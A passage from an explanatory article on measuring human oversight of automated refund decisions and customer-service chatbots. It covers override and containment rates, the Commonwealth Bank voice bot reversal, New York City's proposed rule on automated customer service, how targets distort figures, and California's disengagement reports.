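The analyst should not report to the refund manager, who may have to answer for the result. Somebody on duty should be able to stop the system, because a fault that begins on a Friday evening can cause a weekend of wrong refusals before a director reads about it.

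The retailer also has to decide what happens to claims while the system is off. If it suspended the whole system, staff would have to decide 10,000 claims a week, which would take 1,000 hours at 6 minutes each. Suspending only refusals for lateness is more realistic. If there are 650 of these a week, staff can decide them in 65 hours, but that uses most of the reviewers' 80 available hours. Until the developers correct the fault, the retailer therefore needs either overtime or permission to pay small claims unchecked, and a company that has arranged neither will be reluctant to suspend anything.

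Before restarting the system, the retailer can run the corrected version on past claims affected by the fault to confirm that it decides them correctly. The retailer should also pay the customers whose claims the faulty version wrongly refused.

### Measures to pair with the override rate

Serious problems can leave the override rate exactly where it was. In the table below, it is 5.4% in all three weeks.

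| | Baseline | Less careful reviewers | Weaker AI system, less watchful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 32% | 36% |
| False override rate | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Overrides | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Share of overrides later judged right | 65% | 30% | 67% |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 30 | 68 | 128 |
| Upheld objections, if 40% of those customers object | 12 | 27 | 51 |

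Auditing a sample of overrides would reveal the less careful reviewers, because far fewer of their overrides are correct. It would miss a weaker system combined with less watchful reviewers, because the share of correct overrides is then slightly higher than at the baseline, even though four times as many wrong refusals reach customers. A new seeded test would detect the lower catch rate in both cases, and the complaints team would notice the extra objections.

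The retailer could audit 30 overrides each week and repeat the full seeded test every quarter. Repeat contacts about the same problem can give an earlier warning than upheld complaints. They include some customers who never file a formal complaint, such as one who asks the chatbot three times where the £40 is.

The last measure to add is the share of promised remedies that customers receive. In the example week, reviewers ordered 93 full refunds and 89 arrived. If only 60 had arrived, about a third of the customers who had won their case would be without their money, even if the reviewers' decisions were as good as ever.

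### The containment rate

Many customer service departments pay closer attention to the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a person, than to the override rate. Managers like it because each contained contact appears to save staff time and because the chatbot software can calculate the rate automatically.

The containment rate is flawed because it counts customers who gave up as contained, along with those whose problem the chatbot solved. Suppose 1,000 customers use a chatbot. It solves the problem for 500, 200 give up, and 300 reach a person, so the containment rate is 70%. The company then moves the option to reach a person into a submenu. Now the chatbot solves the problem for 480, 320 give up, and 200 reach a person. Containment has risen to 80%, although the chatbot helps fewer people.

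This also distorts the override figures. A customer who gives up never reaches the employee who could have reversed the refusal, so the company records neither an objection nor an overturned decision. A rising containment rate can therefore make the chatbot and its refusals look better even as more wrong refusals stand.

A containment rate is even less useful when it combines different kinds of problems. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, so these percentages are probably out of date. But a company that still has a similar gap could report a respectable average while failing most customers who dispute a charge.

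### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse a staffing decision that it had based partly on such a figure. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It admitted that its assessment had not adequately covered all relevant business considerations, and that the jobs were not redundant. Affected staff could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

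The bank's figure and the union's account can both be true if the bot handled 2,000 calls while total calls grew by more than that. The figure doesn't show how many of the 2,000 callers had their problem solved or how many rang again. Nobody has established that failed bot calls caused the extra work, so the case is stronger evidence against planning staff numbers from one figure than against the bot.

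Simple arithmetic should also have raised doubts. If all 45 jobs were full-time at 38 hours a week, they provided 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. Breaks, training and follow-up work account for some of that time, but the calls would still have to be unusually long to occupy 45 people. A comparison with overtime, waiting times and repeat calls over the following months would have been a sounder basis for cutting jobs.

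### New York City's proposed rule

New York City wants companies to count some of what a containment rate leaves out. On 20 October 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. The official text is in the department's notice of public hearing. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. It would cover every system in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication, including old telephone menus as well as chatbots.

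Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative, and that failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice. A company that promises customer service would also break the proposed rules if its system repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers.

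Under the rule, the city would presume a violation if a company runs an automated system and offers no route to human help. The company could rebut that presumption, so customers would not have an absolute right to a person. Brinsa describes the standard route as a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait.

If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company may offer one of seven alternatives: staff hours, a phone number, live chat, a contact form, a text line, an email address, or the option to leave a message and request a callback within a stated time. The owner of the cracked kettle who types "agent" at ten in the evening may therefore receive only an email address.

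Companies would have to keep logs of these interactions. According to the summary on Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the logs distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative. At least once a year, companies would also have to compile several figures, including:

- how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer to a person, and
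- how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours.

Counting returning customers helps check the number of contacts a company reports as resolved. If a company reports that its chatbot resolved 90% of contacts, but a third of contacts come from people who had also contacted it two days earlier, the 90% is hard to believe. California's AB 1609, which sets time limits for reaching a person, does not require companies to produce these figures.

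The department could seek restitution for customers, along with fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The fines would be small for a large company unless the department counted many violations, so restitution may matter more. Under the proposal, relying on technology would also be no defence to a violation of any law the department enforces, so a company could not excuse a deceptive answer by saying a chatbot wrote it.

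### What New York's counts would miss

Counting customers who return within 72 hours misses those who give up for good, the people a chatbot has failed most completely. Whether the count of resolved contacts includes them depends on what a company accepts as "resolved". If it treats a closed chat as a solved problem, that count becomes another containment rate.

The 72-hour window is also short for refunds. If a company promises the money within five working days and it never comes, the customer has no reason to return until after the window has closed. A window of 14 or 30 days would catch more of these failures, but it would also include more people with a new, unrelated question. Matching returning customers by order number would exclude most of them.

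Yearly figures come too late to reveal a temporary fault. If a system counted from dispatch for six weeks, the annual total might barely change, and the retailer would learn about the fault months after its customers did. The retailer should calculate the same figures weekly for its own use, even if the city wants them only once a year.

The most serious gap is the lack of a record of what happens after the transfer. Chatbots Behaving Badly notes that the logs do not show whether a person corrected the charge or made the promised callback. A company could log every transfer even if the staff who received them could only read out the refusal. To close this gap, it would need to record the outcome of each transferred case and whether the customer received the remedy.

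### Business objections and the rule's status

The closest business objections concern a separate package of AI bills before the New York City Council. In testimony submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues that broad definitions could capture routine tools, including customer service technologies, that pose much less risk than the most powerful AI systems. Tomkowitz also asks the city to set clear standards before enforcing anything, and warns that local rules add to a patchwork of laws.

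The argument about risk has limited force against the customer service rule, because a simple telephone menu can keep someone from a refund as well as an advanced chatbot can. The demand for clear standards is a stronger objection, because companies and the city may disagree about when a queue becomes "unreasonably" long or how many useless menus are too many. The single-step transfer is much more definite, and a company that offers it at least avoids the presumption.

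Companies could also receive too many calls. When the US government earlier planned to let customers reach a live representative by pressing one button, Forrester's *US Government Tackles “Doom Loops” (But Risks Customer Service Chaos)* warned of disorder in its title. If every customer can skip the chatbot, people with simple questions may join the same queue as people whose accounts are frozen. New York's rule reduces that risk by letting a company offer a callback or an email address when its queue is too long, but this makes the rule less useful to a customer who needs help that day.

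The rule had not taken effect by mid-November. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale dated 17 November, still describes it as proposed, and the city had scheduled the public hearing for 19 November. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get a transition period.

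The department needs the rule partly because, as WilmerHale explains, it can't currently challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking process. The UNCAP Act, a bill introduced on 12 November, would let it act faster. If the bill passes, a company whose chatbot traps customers could face a challenge even over conduct the final rule does not mention.

### How targets spoil the figures

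Once a company rewards people for a figure, they find ways to improve the figure without improving the service. If the retailer required each reviewer to override at least 13 refusals a week, a reviewer with nine on Friday afternoon would look for four more. Small claims from polite customers would be the easiest to pay. The override rate would stay close to 5.4% and inside its limits, so the retailer could no longer use it to detect problems.

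Penalties distort behaviour in the opposite direction. A general penalty for overrides encourages reviewers to approve doubtful refusals or to correct them outside the software. Penalising only mistaken overrides can also discourage correct ones, though it seems fairer. Reviewers might then overturn only the clearest errors, say 40 a week, along with 4 correct refusals. The share of overrides later judged right would rise from 65% to 91%, but the number of wrong refusals reaching customers would double from 30 to 60.

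Repeat contacts are no safer as a target. A company could immediately reduce the number of customers who return within 72 hours by telling everyone to wait four working days before getting in touch again, without giving anyone more help.

The retailer can reduce these problems by using the figures to decide what to investigate rather than to set reviewers' pay. It should still hold reviewers to a standard, but judge them by reading their cases. It also helps if somebody outside the refund team calculates the figures and chooses the sample, so that the team has less opportunity to select favourable cases.

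### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars are a public example of an intervention rate that companies could influence. California rules that took effect in 2014 required companies testing these cars on the state's public roads to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had "disengaged". A disengagement occurred when the technology failed and switched off, or when safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists and investors soon ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

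A takeover by a test driver resembles an override, and the definition left companies to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. It listed 341 disengagements, of which 272 followed a failure the technology detected and 69 were takeovers for safety. Google did not report takeovers it considered routine. It concluded from computer simulations that the car would have hit something in 13 of the 69 cases if the driver had not intervened.

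Google's cars went about 1,200 miles per disengagement, 6,100 miles per safety takeover or 33,000 miles per avoided collision, depending on which events one counts. Each figure is a reasonable measure, but comparing companies means little unless they all classify takeovers the same way. Simulation may well be the best way to identify the serious cases, but outsiders could not check the result.

Companies could also change the rate by choosing where to drive. A car needs fewer interventions on a quiet suburban road than in central San Francisco, just as adding thousands of easy approvals to the queue would lower the retailer's override rate. The rate also depends on which miles count as autonomous. Tesla reported 182 disengagements over 550 miles for 2016, but few or no autonomous miles in the following years. Its customers were driving with its software throughout, but Tesla classed it as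 driver assistance, which the reports did not cover.

The incentive could also make testing less safe, because a company that wants a low rate has a reason to let its test drivers wait longer before they take over, and a driver who waits too long may crash. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that disengagements were a poor measure of whether a car was ready for commercial use. Cruise had an interest in how people judged its cars, but the objection is sound for the reasons above.

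In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, such as system failures that affect driving and vehicles stuck on the road. Reporting specific events depends less on a company's judgement, although someone still has to define what counts as a failure.

A retailer that publishes its override rate can avoid part of this problem by disclosing what it left out. For the example week, it would report the 108 overrides, the 2,000 reviewed refusals, the 42 reviewer actions it did not count as overrides, and why it didn't count them.
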